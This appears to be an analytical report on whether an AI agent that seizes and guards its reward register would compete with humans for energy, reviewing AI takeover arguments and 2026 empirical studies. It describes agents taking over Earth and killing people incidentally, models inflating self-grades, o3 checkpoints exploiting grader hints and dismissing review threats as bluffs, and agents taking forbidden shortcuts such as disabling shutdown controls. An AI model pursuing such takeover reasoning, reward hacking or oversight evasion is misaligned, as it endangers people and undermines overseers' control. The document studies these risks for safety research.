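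A register that always reads 1 comes closer to that exception than a civilisation does, because it never has to change. The agent's defences don't qualify, because watching for comets or rivals means continually taking in new observations and discarding old ones. In the very long run, most of the energy the agent needs might therefore go to guarding the register rather than maintaining it.

### Limits on growth

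The agent couldn't solve its energy problem by growing forever. Krauss and Starkman argue that a civilisation can recover only a finite amount of energy however the universe expands, and even if it is infinite. They put the resulting limit at more than 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ years, depending on assumptions about physics and biology. They say wormholes or artificially created universes might offer a way around it, but consider this much more speculative.

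The speed of light limits how fast the agent can grow in the meantime. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that its number of copies can grow no faster than t³, because after t years it can have reached only a sphere with a radius of t light-years. Independent backups need only logarithmic growth, which is far slower. The limit would allow enough growth even for a defence with much poorer returns. If doubling the agent's resources only halved its yearly risk, growth at t³ would make that risk fall as 1/t³. These yearly risks add up to a finite total, so the agent would still have a chance of lasting forever.

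Cosmic expansion removes that chance because it eventually stops the agent's resources from growing. Galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together are moving apart ever faster, so the agent will at some point be unable to reach new ones. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) estimates that the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours will be entirely separate from other groups of galaxies in about 100 billion years. Finnveden and colleagues cite a similar estimate of 150 billion years. Even probes that left today at 99% of the speed of light could reach only about 2% of the bright galaxies in the observable universe. Once the agent's resources stop growing, its yearly risk stops falling, and it is certain to lose everything eventually.

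The expansion also gives the agent a deadline. It might not need the energy of a distant galaxy for 10⁴⁰ years, but it would have to send a probe within the next few billion years to get there at all. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* finds that a civilisation hauling matter back before it moves out of reach would turn a noticeable fraction of whole galaxies into radiation. It considers changing the rate of expansion unlikely to be possible.

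Finnveden and colleagues observe that an institution that controls its whole group of galaxies when the others become unreachable will never face outside interference again. An agent in that position would no longer need ever more resources to guard against rivals. However, the other galaxies will remain reachable for at least 100 billion years, and rivals could be a concern until then.

But copies in isolated groups of galaxies can't replace one another. If each group has the same constant hazard rate and n groups start out with a copy, the expected time until the last one is lost is

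(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

times the expected lifetime of a single group. Even if all 4.13 billion reachable galaxies were isolated from one another, this would be only about 23 times as long as one galaxy could expect to last. A few backups that can repair each other are worth far more than billions that can't.

Dyson calculated that over about 10⁶⁵ years even the hardest rock behaves like a liquid, because its atoms slowly change places. An agent could counter this by rewriting its register in fresh material for as long as it had energy. It would have no known defence if the particles that make up atoms decayed, and physicists don't know whether they do. Sandberg and Armstrong call the instability of matter "the ultimate common-mode risk", since every possible backup is made of matter.

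Empty space might be unstable too. A region of it could settle into a lower-energy state, and the change would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Copies in galaxies already too far away for light to reach would survive, but each would face the same danger from its own surroundings.

An unavoidable hazard acts like a discount rate, so a large one would make most other long-term protection pointless. But a danger that takes 10⁶⁵ years to arrive acts like a rate very close to zero, so the agent would have almost as much reason to prepare for every earlier threat as if it could live forever.

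## Whether the agent and humans would need the same energy

Defences against comets, exploding stars and the death of the Sun would use only a tiny part of the energy in the Solar System. People need only a tiny part too, yet Cohen, Hutter and Osborne expect the agent to leave them nothing. In The Conversation, they predict a contest "for every joule of usable energy on Earth", because the agent would want all of it for a fortress around its camera. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen said a contest between that fortress and people's food would be "a bad game to lose".

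An endless demand for protection isn't enough to produce this contest. A collector who can never have enough rare stamps is no danger to a neighbour's vegetable garden. The claim also needs three premises:

1. Protecting the register uses the same resources that people live on.
2. Taking those resources costs the agent nothing that matters to it.
3. The agent is able to take them.

### What the three premises require

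Energy is easy to redirect, since electricity used to pump water to a field could run a telescope instead. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves conditions under which reward functions tend to favour gaining power. It then speculates that the best strategies tend to seek nearly all available resources and so to conflict with people, who want them for other purposes. The speculation relies on the very large set of outcomes that an agent with nearly all resources could reach. An agent guarding a register needs only one kind of outcome, so its demand for energy has to come from the endless search for security.

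People also depend on things that a register doesn't need, such as fertile soil and mild weather, but the agent could destroy these while taking something else. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, compare this to chimpanzees, which are endangered because some people want the land and wood, even though many others try to protect them.

*The case that protection never ends* dealt with the drawbacks of using energy, but taking it from someone may also have drawbacks. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models this with an economy in which an AI can take everything held by anyone less powerful. The AI must use resources to become more powerful, and it starts with the weakest people because it needs what they have to overcome the stronger ones. It ends up with everything if, at every level of power, a small increase in power brings in more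 resources than it uses up. If gaining the power to seize one town's generator would use up two generators' worth of resources, the AI stops before that town.

An agent with a register to protect might not stop there. It cares about its security rather than how many generators it has, so it would give up two generators to seize one whose owners were likely to shut the agent down. But if the town was harmless and the attack risky, the agent would have a reason to leave the town alone that an AI counting only generators would not have.

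The premise about ability covers two conditions, that a takeover is possible and that the more advanced player wins. One of Cohen's interviewers said that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agreed that it is hard. He also doubted that a somewhat less advanced agent would carry out a smaller takeover, because people would switch it off.

### The scale

Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a small disc. If its radius is R and its distance from the Sun is d, the share of sunlight that hits it is the area of the disc divided by the area of a sphere with radius d:

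πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

Earth has a radius of 6,400 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or a little under half a billionth. Yudkowsky uses almost the same figure in his essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, republished from Twitter. He adds that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts.

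| Flow of energy | Watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy used by all human bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| All the fuel and electricity people use | about 2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

People's survival depends on the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Crops store around 1% of the light that reaches them, often less, and the rest of the Earth's sunlight keeps the oceans from freezing. An agent that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to let through or replace nearly all the light that now reaches the Earth to keep people alive.

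Closing that gap would give the agent very little extra protection. Suppose it already uses the rest of the Sun's output for defence, and doubling that defence halves its yearly risk of losing the register. Its expected years of reward then grow in proportion to its energy. If it could expect a billion years without the Earth's share, adding that share would extend this by about five and a half months. If protection worked like independent backups, the gain would be too small to matter.

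The gain would be larger against an unknown rival, because returns would fall more slowly. In the earlier example of a rival with between one and a trillion power stations, each thousandfold increase in the agent's strength lowered its risk of defeat by 25 percentage points. At that rate, the Earth's sunlight would lower the risk by about one in 60 billion.

### Cheap, but not free

On one reading of these numbers, people would be fairly safe from an agent that controlled the Sun, because almost any reason to spare them would outweigh such a small gain. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion. They agree that an AI wouldn't lose much by leaving people alone, but it would lose something, so it would still need a reason to do it. It also wouldn't have to choose between the Earth and the rest of space, because it could have both.

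Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The Earth's share of the Sun's output corresponds to about $77 of that fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but his wealth doesn't make it likely that he will unless he also wants to.

To keep the Earth's sunlight through trade, people would have to use it to produce something worth more to the AI than whatever the AI could do with the same light. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently, but Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't make trade more profitable than taking the other country's land. An agent that wants only a secure register would buy only security, and a civilisation that could build collectors around the Sun would probably not need to buy that from people.

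The disagreement therefore depends on whether the agent has any reason to spare people. The agent in the magic-box example has no such reason built in, since it judges every plan by the reward it expects. It would prefer five and a half months of reward to nothing, so it would not spare people.

An agent trained in a less pure way might care slightly about people. *But why would the AI kill us?* observes that horses lost their economic use but are still around because some people enjoy having them. It says that getting an AI to care about people in that way is an unsolved problem.

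Even then, *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"* warns that slight caring needn't lead to a slight share of resources. An AI that cares a trillionth as much about people as about paperclips might give people nothing, rather than a trillionth of its resources, if every joule did more good by its own standards in the paperclip factory.

An agent guarding a register could be easier to persuade to leave Earth its sunlight than the paperclip maker. Suppose each values people's survival at a trillionth of complete success at its main goal. Earth's sunlight would add about 450 trillionths to the number of paperclips, so the paperclip maker takes it. If doubling the guardian's defence halves its risk, the same sunlight would reduce its remaining risk by about 450 trillionths of that risk. When the total remaining risk is below about 0.2%, this gain is worth less than a trillionth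 of complete success, and the guardian leaves the light alone. If it faced an unknown rival, it would gain about 16 trillionths and take the light.

An AI that cared a little about people might still kill them for other reasons. A participant in the online discussion *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia* lists several, including that preserving people might take more resources than expected and that many might die in a conflict during the takeover. Both are much more likely while the agent is still confined to the Earth.

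### While the agent has only the Earth

The comparison with the Sun's output assumes that the agent has already left the Earth and built an enormous industry in space. At first it would have only what is on the planet, where people would already be using nearly all the electricity generated. The Earth receives about 9,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people use, but the agent would need time to build the panels to capture it. Taking over an existing power station might be quicker.

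Time could matter far more to the agent than energy. Suppose it faces a 10% yearly risk of losing its register until its defences are ready, and expects a billion years of reward afterwards. If protecting people delayed the work by a month, the agent would run an extra risk of about 0.8%, an expected loss of roughly eight million years of reward. By comparison, the same agent would lose five and a half months of reward by leaving the Earth its sunlight. If the yearly risk during the work were only one in a million, the expected loss from a month's delay would be about 83 years.

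The length of the delay would depend on how fast the agent's industry grows. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury began with a single square kilometre of solar panels, so the agent could do most of its building away from the Earth. But it could start faster by first expanding on the Earth. If its first factories in space were a thousand times smaller than those it could have built by using up the Earth's resources, they would need about ten doublings to reach the same size. That would take ten months if they doubled every month, or ten years if they doubled every year.

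Industry on that scale could kill people without the agent intending it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most straightforward way for an AI to acquire other solar systems would be to extract the Earth's resources until nobody could live here. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expects industrial expansion to be deadly by default, and mentions the oceans boiling and an AI taking apart living things for energy and materials.

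*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) attributes the danger of overheating to the fact that computers turn the energy they use into heat. It argues that this heat grows in proportion to the amount and speed of computing. This holds only if efficiency doesn't improve, but an agent that kept adding machines could produce more heat even with more efficient hardware.

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and the heat a surface gives off grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. By a rough calculation, if the agent's industry released another 10% as heat, or about 600 times the energy people use now, the average temperature would rise by roughly 7°C. To raise the average to the boiling point of water, it would have to release nearly twice as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, or about 11,000 times what people use now. An industry that started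 at today's size would pass these levels after about nine and 13 doublings, respectively. Melting ice and extra water vapour would probably make the warming worse.

The calculation applies to fusion, stored fuel and power beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight that lands on the Earth turns into heat anyway. They could still starve people by covering farmland.

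Overheating the Earth would cause problems for the agent too, because machines are harder to cool in hot surroundings. This gives it a reason to move heavy industry into space before the oceans boil, but not necessarily before farming fails.

An AI with a very weak preference for keeping people alive might keep them in a shelter and let everything outside it die, because that would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Storing their minds on computers might take much less again. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would probably use less than a billionth of an AI's resources. That estimate is a share of everything the AI eventually controls, so it can be tiny even if preserving the Earth takes up a large part of the AI's resources in its first year.

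The threat that people pose to the register would also affect how risky it was for the agent to wait for them. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks people would fight back against deadly industrialisation, so a slow and accidental extinction is unlikely. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. An agent that had disarmed people without killing them would face a lower risk and could build more slowly.

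### Once the agent has the Sun

The agent would have less reason to hurry once it was secure, but it might not want the Sun to keep burning. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the matter within four light-years of the Earth, and that an AI needn't use energy quickly to compute. An agent that plans far ahead might prefer to take the Sun apart and store it as fuel. The sunlight that reaches the Earth in one second carries enough energy to run a one-watt register for 5.5 billion years.

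If the agent put out the Sun, there would be no sunlight to let through a gap in its collectors, so it would have to light the Earth artificially to help people. With fusion, that would use about four parts in a trillion of the Sun's mass over a billion years, before losses in the lamps. That is still a tiny amount, but the agent would have to build and maintain the lamps for people's benefit. An agent that didn't care about people wouldn't do that, though it might have left a gap by accident.

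The order of events is bad for people because they would have to survive the months or years when protecting them took the most resources before reaching the time when it took few. The agent would probably need a stronger reason to preserve them through that early period than the very slight one that would be enough later.

### Leaving with the register

People in online discussions have suggested that the agent might avoid the contest by building a spacecraft and leaving with its register. If it only wants to keep the register at 1, it could stop somewhere between the galaxies where nobody would look for it. People would keep the Earth, and the agent would avoid the risk of fighting them.

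A register travelling by itself would need little fuel to keep running. Running it on one watt for 100 million years would take about 120 kilograms of uranium-235, if the agent turned a third of the heat into electricity. People have already sent spacecraft out of the Solar System, so the agent wouldn't need a new kind of rocket if it was willing to travel slowly. But it would have to leave most of its planning ability behind, because the planning program might need millions of times as much power as the register.

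The agent should prefer to leave if it is less likely to lose the register by hiding than by staying and taking control. A weak agent might well find hiding safer. A powerful one could easily defeat people but might worry about what they would build after it left. In hiding, it would also have a finite supply of fuel and little material for repairs, so staying would look better the further ahead it planned.

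If the agent accepts backups, it might not have to choose between leaving and building a fortress. It could send one register into deep space and fortify another, and the pair would be safer than either alone. Leaving for good makes the most sense if the agent treats one particular register as irreplaceable, or if the fortress would attract enemies who might then search for the spacecraft.

The agent's departure might not help people for long either. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. He thinks its developer would call that a failure and build another AI. Developers who kept losing agents this way would try to build one that stayed. MIRI published his argument as a reply to people who expect superintelligences to be easygoing, but it applies equally to the hope that they will all leave.

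### Sharing a comet shield

Cohen expected two equally advanced agents to share defences such as a comet deflection system but to "leave us out of the loop", as he put it in the Hear This Idea interview. Each agent could have its reward kept at the maximum forever, and would lose far less by sharing than by risking damage from the other.

The same comet shield would protect people on Earth, and the agent would probably build it whether or not they contributed. But if the agent moved its registers to other stars, it would have nothing nearby to protect and so no reason to keep deflecting comets away from Earth.

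People also need much more than a shield. Once two agents have a shared defence, running a second register takes about one more watt, plus the power for the second agent's program. Keeping people alive takes farmland, water, a stable climate and nearly all the Earth's sunlight, none of which makes the register safer. Cohen's agents can share a great deal because their goals are almost the same, while people and the agent have only the comet shield and a few similar projects in common.

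Cohen's argument also depends on each agent being able to harm the other. People might be able to harm the agent at first, especially while it relied on them to run power stations and make spare parts. They could then demand land and food in exchange for their help. But once the agent could do without them, it would have no reason to keep the bargain unless it would lose something else by breaking it.

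People could try to strengthen their position with AIs of their own. Cohen thinks this would fail if those AIs also wanted to seize their rewards. The most advanced agent could tell them it would build a helper to take over the world and keep every AI's reward at the maximum forever. They would only have to let it happen, and he sees no reason for them to refuse.

One of the interviewers suggested giving an AI the goal of thwarting the first agent instead. Such an AI couldn't accept the offer, because it would want the other agent's reward to be 0. Cohen considered this very unstable. He compared the two AIs to basketball players shooting from opposite sides of the court while people hope the balls collide above the basket every time, because as soon as one player slipped, the other would score.

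An AI that wanted people to live well would be a better ally. The agent guarding the register couldn't win it over by giving it a register that read 1, and unlike the thwarting AI, it wouldn't need to keep the agent's reward at 0. If the two were about equally powerful, Cohen's reasoning about equals would work in people's favour. They could share the comet shield, and the agent could give up the Earth and the half a billionth of the Sun's output that reaches it. The agent would lose far less that way than in a war.

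## What tests of present AI systems show

Researchers have begun to test parts of the argument on existing AI systems, mostly language models. A direct test of whether an agent would keep adding protection would need an agent that

1. controls its own reward,
2. expects to keep that control for a long time, and
3. can spend resources on protecting it.

The experimenters would then offer the agent more and more resources and record when it stopped taking them. They would also need to compare an agent that expects to lose control of its reward after ten steps with one that expects to keep it for ten million. If the first takes as much as the second, it probably isn't taking the resources for protection.

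No experiment published by October 2026 appears to meet all three conditions. The closest proposal is what Redwood Research calls an honest test. Developers would give an AI full control over its own training inside an isolated container, tell it truthfully that they had done so, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. This would test whether the AI seizes its reward, but not whether it then protects it. To test that as well, the developers would have to leave the container running, expose the reward to some danger and let the AI use computing time to reduce it. The AI would also have to believe the developers, and Redwood Research thinks it might well not, since they could interrupt it as soon as it misbehaved and train it to act differently.

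Existing experiments bear on narrower premises, namely that a model cares about reward, that it cares over a long span, or that it gathers more than its task needs. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. For example, showing that a model will cheat for reward does not show that it will gather extra resources.

### Models that grade their own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) let two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, set their own reward. The three tasks were identifying whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Over 500 rounds, training made outputs that had received above-average reward more likely.

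The experiment had three versions. In the first, the models only answered, and the reward was the answer's real score. In the second, they also graded their answers from 0 to 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward.

When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95. The summaries' real score, based on how closely they matched a reference summary, stayed at about 0.05. That score was about 0.20 when the reward came from outside, so control over its reward also made Llama's summaries worse. Mistral inflated its grades too but still got 75% of its arithmetic right, which suggests that a model can take over its reward and keep doing its task.

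On summaries, grades exceeded real scores by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so separating the grade from the reward removed only part of the inflation. The rest was ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, the same separation reduced the gap from about 0.20 to around zero or below.

These results are only weak evidence about whether a model has reward as a goal. If Turner is right that training strengthens whatever came before a reward, the models could have learned to write high grades without representing grades as rewards. Nobody tried to take the grading away from the models, so they also had nothing to defend.

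The experiment also gives no evidence about whether an agent cares about the long term. Africa and Ting prove that if an agent can always give itself a reward of 1, and honest work never brings more than some lower amount r, the agent gives up at least 1 − r with each honest action. The proof holds for every value of the discount factor γ, including zero, where the agent cares only about its next reward. Such an agent would therefore inflate its grades just as readily as one with a long horizon.

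### Signs of score-seeking

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists things that current AIs routinely do to score well. They write the expected answers to tests directly into their code, train models on test data, and play down problems in their work. But any of these could be a habit. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests, for example, may do so without ever considering what its grader rewards.

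Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tried to separate such habits from an interest in the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One copy learned that the automatic grader preferred a certain coding style and that the developers preferred the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

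grader gap = (share of the first copy's code in that style) − (share of the second copy's code in that style).

If the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that sided with the developers would have a negative gap. The researchers instilled the beliefs through training because a model may distrust claims in its instructions.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's model o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to be larger in later checkpoints. When the researchers set the users, the developers and an invented EU regulation against one another, the gaps stayed small.

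The tests showed a similar change in honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promise at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

The researchers checked the method on models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit their graders. In one, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, that training had raised the grader gap from 33 to 86 points on one coding feature. A second model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which fits Redwood Research's view that it had learned the behaviour less thoroughly.

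This is better evidence than grade inflation that the models care about reward, because changing their beliefs about the grader changed what they did. But the models never controlled their reward, and the measure doesn't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler experiment that compared early and late o3 checkpoints with the released model. Each model was instructed to give one answer, but a stray piece of data suggested that the grader would reward another. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, noticed that the grader rewarded even ones, and answered 4.

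The late checkpoint followed such hints more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3 did. It could decode a hint written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. It sometimes followed the hint even after being told that doing so would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning if it did. In some of those cases, it decided that the threat of review was a bluff.

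This also bears on caring about reward, because it suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened the tendency and that later safety training weakened or hid it. According to figures quoted in an exchange about the experiment, reviewers confirmed reasoning about oversight or scoring in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding assistant inside the company, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. One participant in the exchange suspected that these were undercounts. The figures also don't measure how often models seek reward, because a model can think about how someone will judge its work without acting on that thought.

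Other models also reason, without special prompting, about what their grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues cite several reports of this, including an evaluation of GPT-5.6 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Such reasoning is relevant to the premise that an AI cares about reward, but not to the other two premises.

### How far ahead present models look

There is much less evidence about whether AI systems care about reward over the long term. Redwood Research expects many score-seeking AIs to care only about their current task. The researcher who built the toy environment doubts that the late o3 checkpoint was coherently pursuing a long-term goal, because it wasn't capable of long tasks. But he also rejects the reassuring view that it cared only about its current reward, since a model that wanted reward for some later purpose might behave the same way.

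The usual suggestion for telling these apart is an honest test. But nearly any interaction led this checkpoint to reason at great length about the environment's real purpose, what the testers would want it to think, and then what they would want it to think about that. An experimenter could hardly persuade such a model that it would control its reward for a million years.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, reported in October 2026 that a model called GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its later behaviour. This is more direct evidence about the long span than a high grader gap. However, a model that considers a later effect might not give up anything now to bring it about.

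Short-sighted motives might also change while a model is in use. Redwood Research describes how one copy of an AI, perhaps working on an unusually ambitious task, could adopt a long-term goal and spread it to other copies through shared notes or memory. A copy that cares only about its current reward has little reason to spread that preference, whereas one with a long-term goal gains from having more copies work towards it. This argument is speculative, not an observation, but it means a test before release might not show how far ahead the AI would look once in use.

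*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) notes that its grader-gap method could also measure other dispositions. Researchers might apply it here by teaching one copy of a model that control of its reward lasts for a minute and another that it lasts for a century, and then comparing how much protection each copy acquires.

### Taking more than the task needs

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for both reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and self-preservation as "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence exists but has serious limits. Its eight categories did not include acquiring resources, but two newer benchmarks do cover it.

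In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven leading language models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them ten maintenance jobs in a row. The researchers defined the least access and the fewest resources each job required. AI judges flagged anything beyond that, including hoarding computing power, granting oneself extra permissions, resisting shutdown, changing the system without authority and hiding one's actions. In some runs, the researchers also warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests.

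Across 2,800 tasks, the models did such things in 0 to about 5% of cases, depending on the model, after the researchers corrected for the judges' errors. When the researchers told models outright to seek power, the judges caught every case, so missed obvious examples probably don't explain the low rates.

The benchmark results suggest that present models seldom gather more than a task needs unprompted. They provide little evidence about an agent that has seized its reward register, because the models tested had no register to protect and would have gained little from spare computing power after the tenth job.

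*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests whether AI agents take forbidden shortcuts. In one task, a cloud service is about to run out of money. The agent can scale the service down and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to use someone else's computing account or disable a shutdown control.

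Ten models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the researchers blocked the permitted route, leaving the shortcut as the only way to finish the task. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The models therefore seem to have broken rules mostly to get what the task required, which is different from building up a reserve. The benchmark did not test whether they would have kept taking credits once the service was safe.

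### Agents told to gather energy

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that comes closer to the contest over energy that Cohen and his co-authors predict. Five small language models each had a store of energy that shrank with every word they generated. They could gain 200, 500 or 800 units by answering an exam question, depending on its difficulty. A model that ran out of energy shut down until another model donated some to it.

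The instructions told every agent to survive. In the competitive version they also told it to maximise its own energy, and in the cooperative version to maximise the group's. The agents didn't learn these goals from reward. The simulation can therefore show how models carry out an instruction to gather energy, but not that they would want energy without being told to.

Larger models normally used more energy per word. The table also includes a competitive version in which every model used the same amount.

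| Model | Energy earned per unit used, competing | The same, cooperating | Share of actions spent donating, cooperating | Energy earned per unit used, competing with equal costs per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 1.39 | 0.71 | 29% | 2.67 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1.13 | 0.91 | 3% | 2.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.42 | 0.86 | 9% | 2.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 13% | 1.74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0% | 1.51 |

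In the competitive version, no model donated anything. The three smaller models survived all 30 rounds, and the two larger ones shut down in every run. When a one-sentence change made the group's energy the goal, the smaller models donated to revive the larger ones, and two of the smaller models sometimes shut down as a result.

When all the agents used the same amount of energy per word, none shut down. Resting would have used ten units of energy a day, plus the energy used in deciding, but no agent rested in more than 3% of its actions. They kept earning although they were in little danger. They had been told to maximise their energy, so they may have continued because they were following that instruction rather than because they could never have enough.

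The agents rarely attacked one another. In another version, an agent could pay ten units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times and only when competing. Sabotage used up an agent's action for the day, so the agent also lost the chance to earn that day. Competing agents more often tried to gain through advice, either by steering several rivals towards the same job, where they would have to split the reward, or by asking for donations.

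Hansen and colleagues ran each version only five times and warn that different wording could change the results considerably. A closer test of the argument about reward registers would leave energy out of the instructions. It would give the agents lasting control of a reward, let them discover that energy helps protect it, and measure how much energy they gather.
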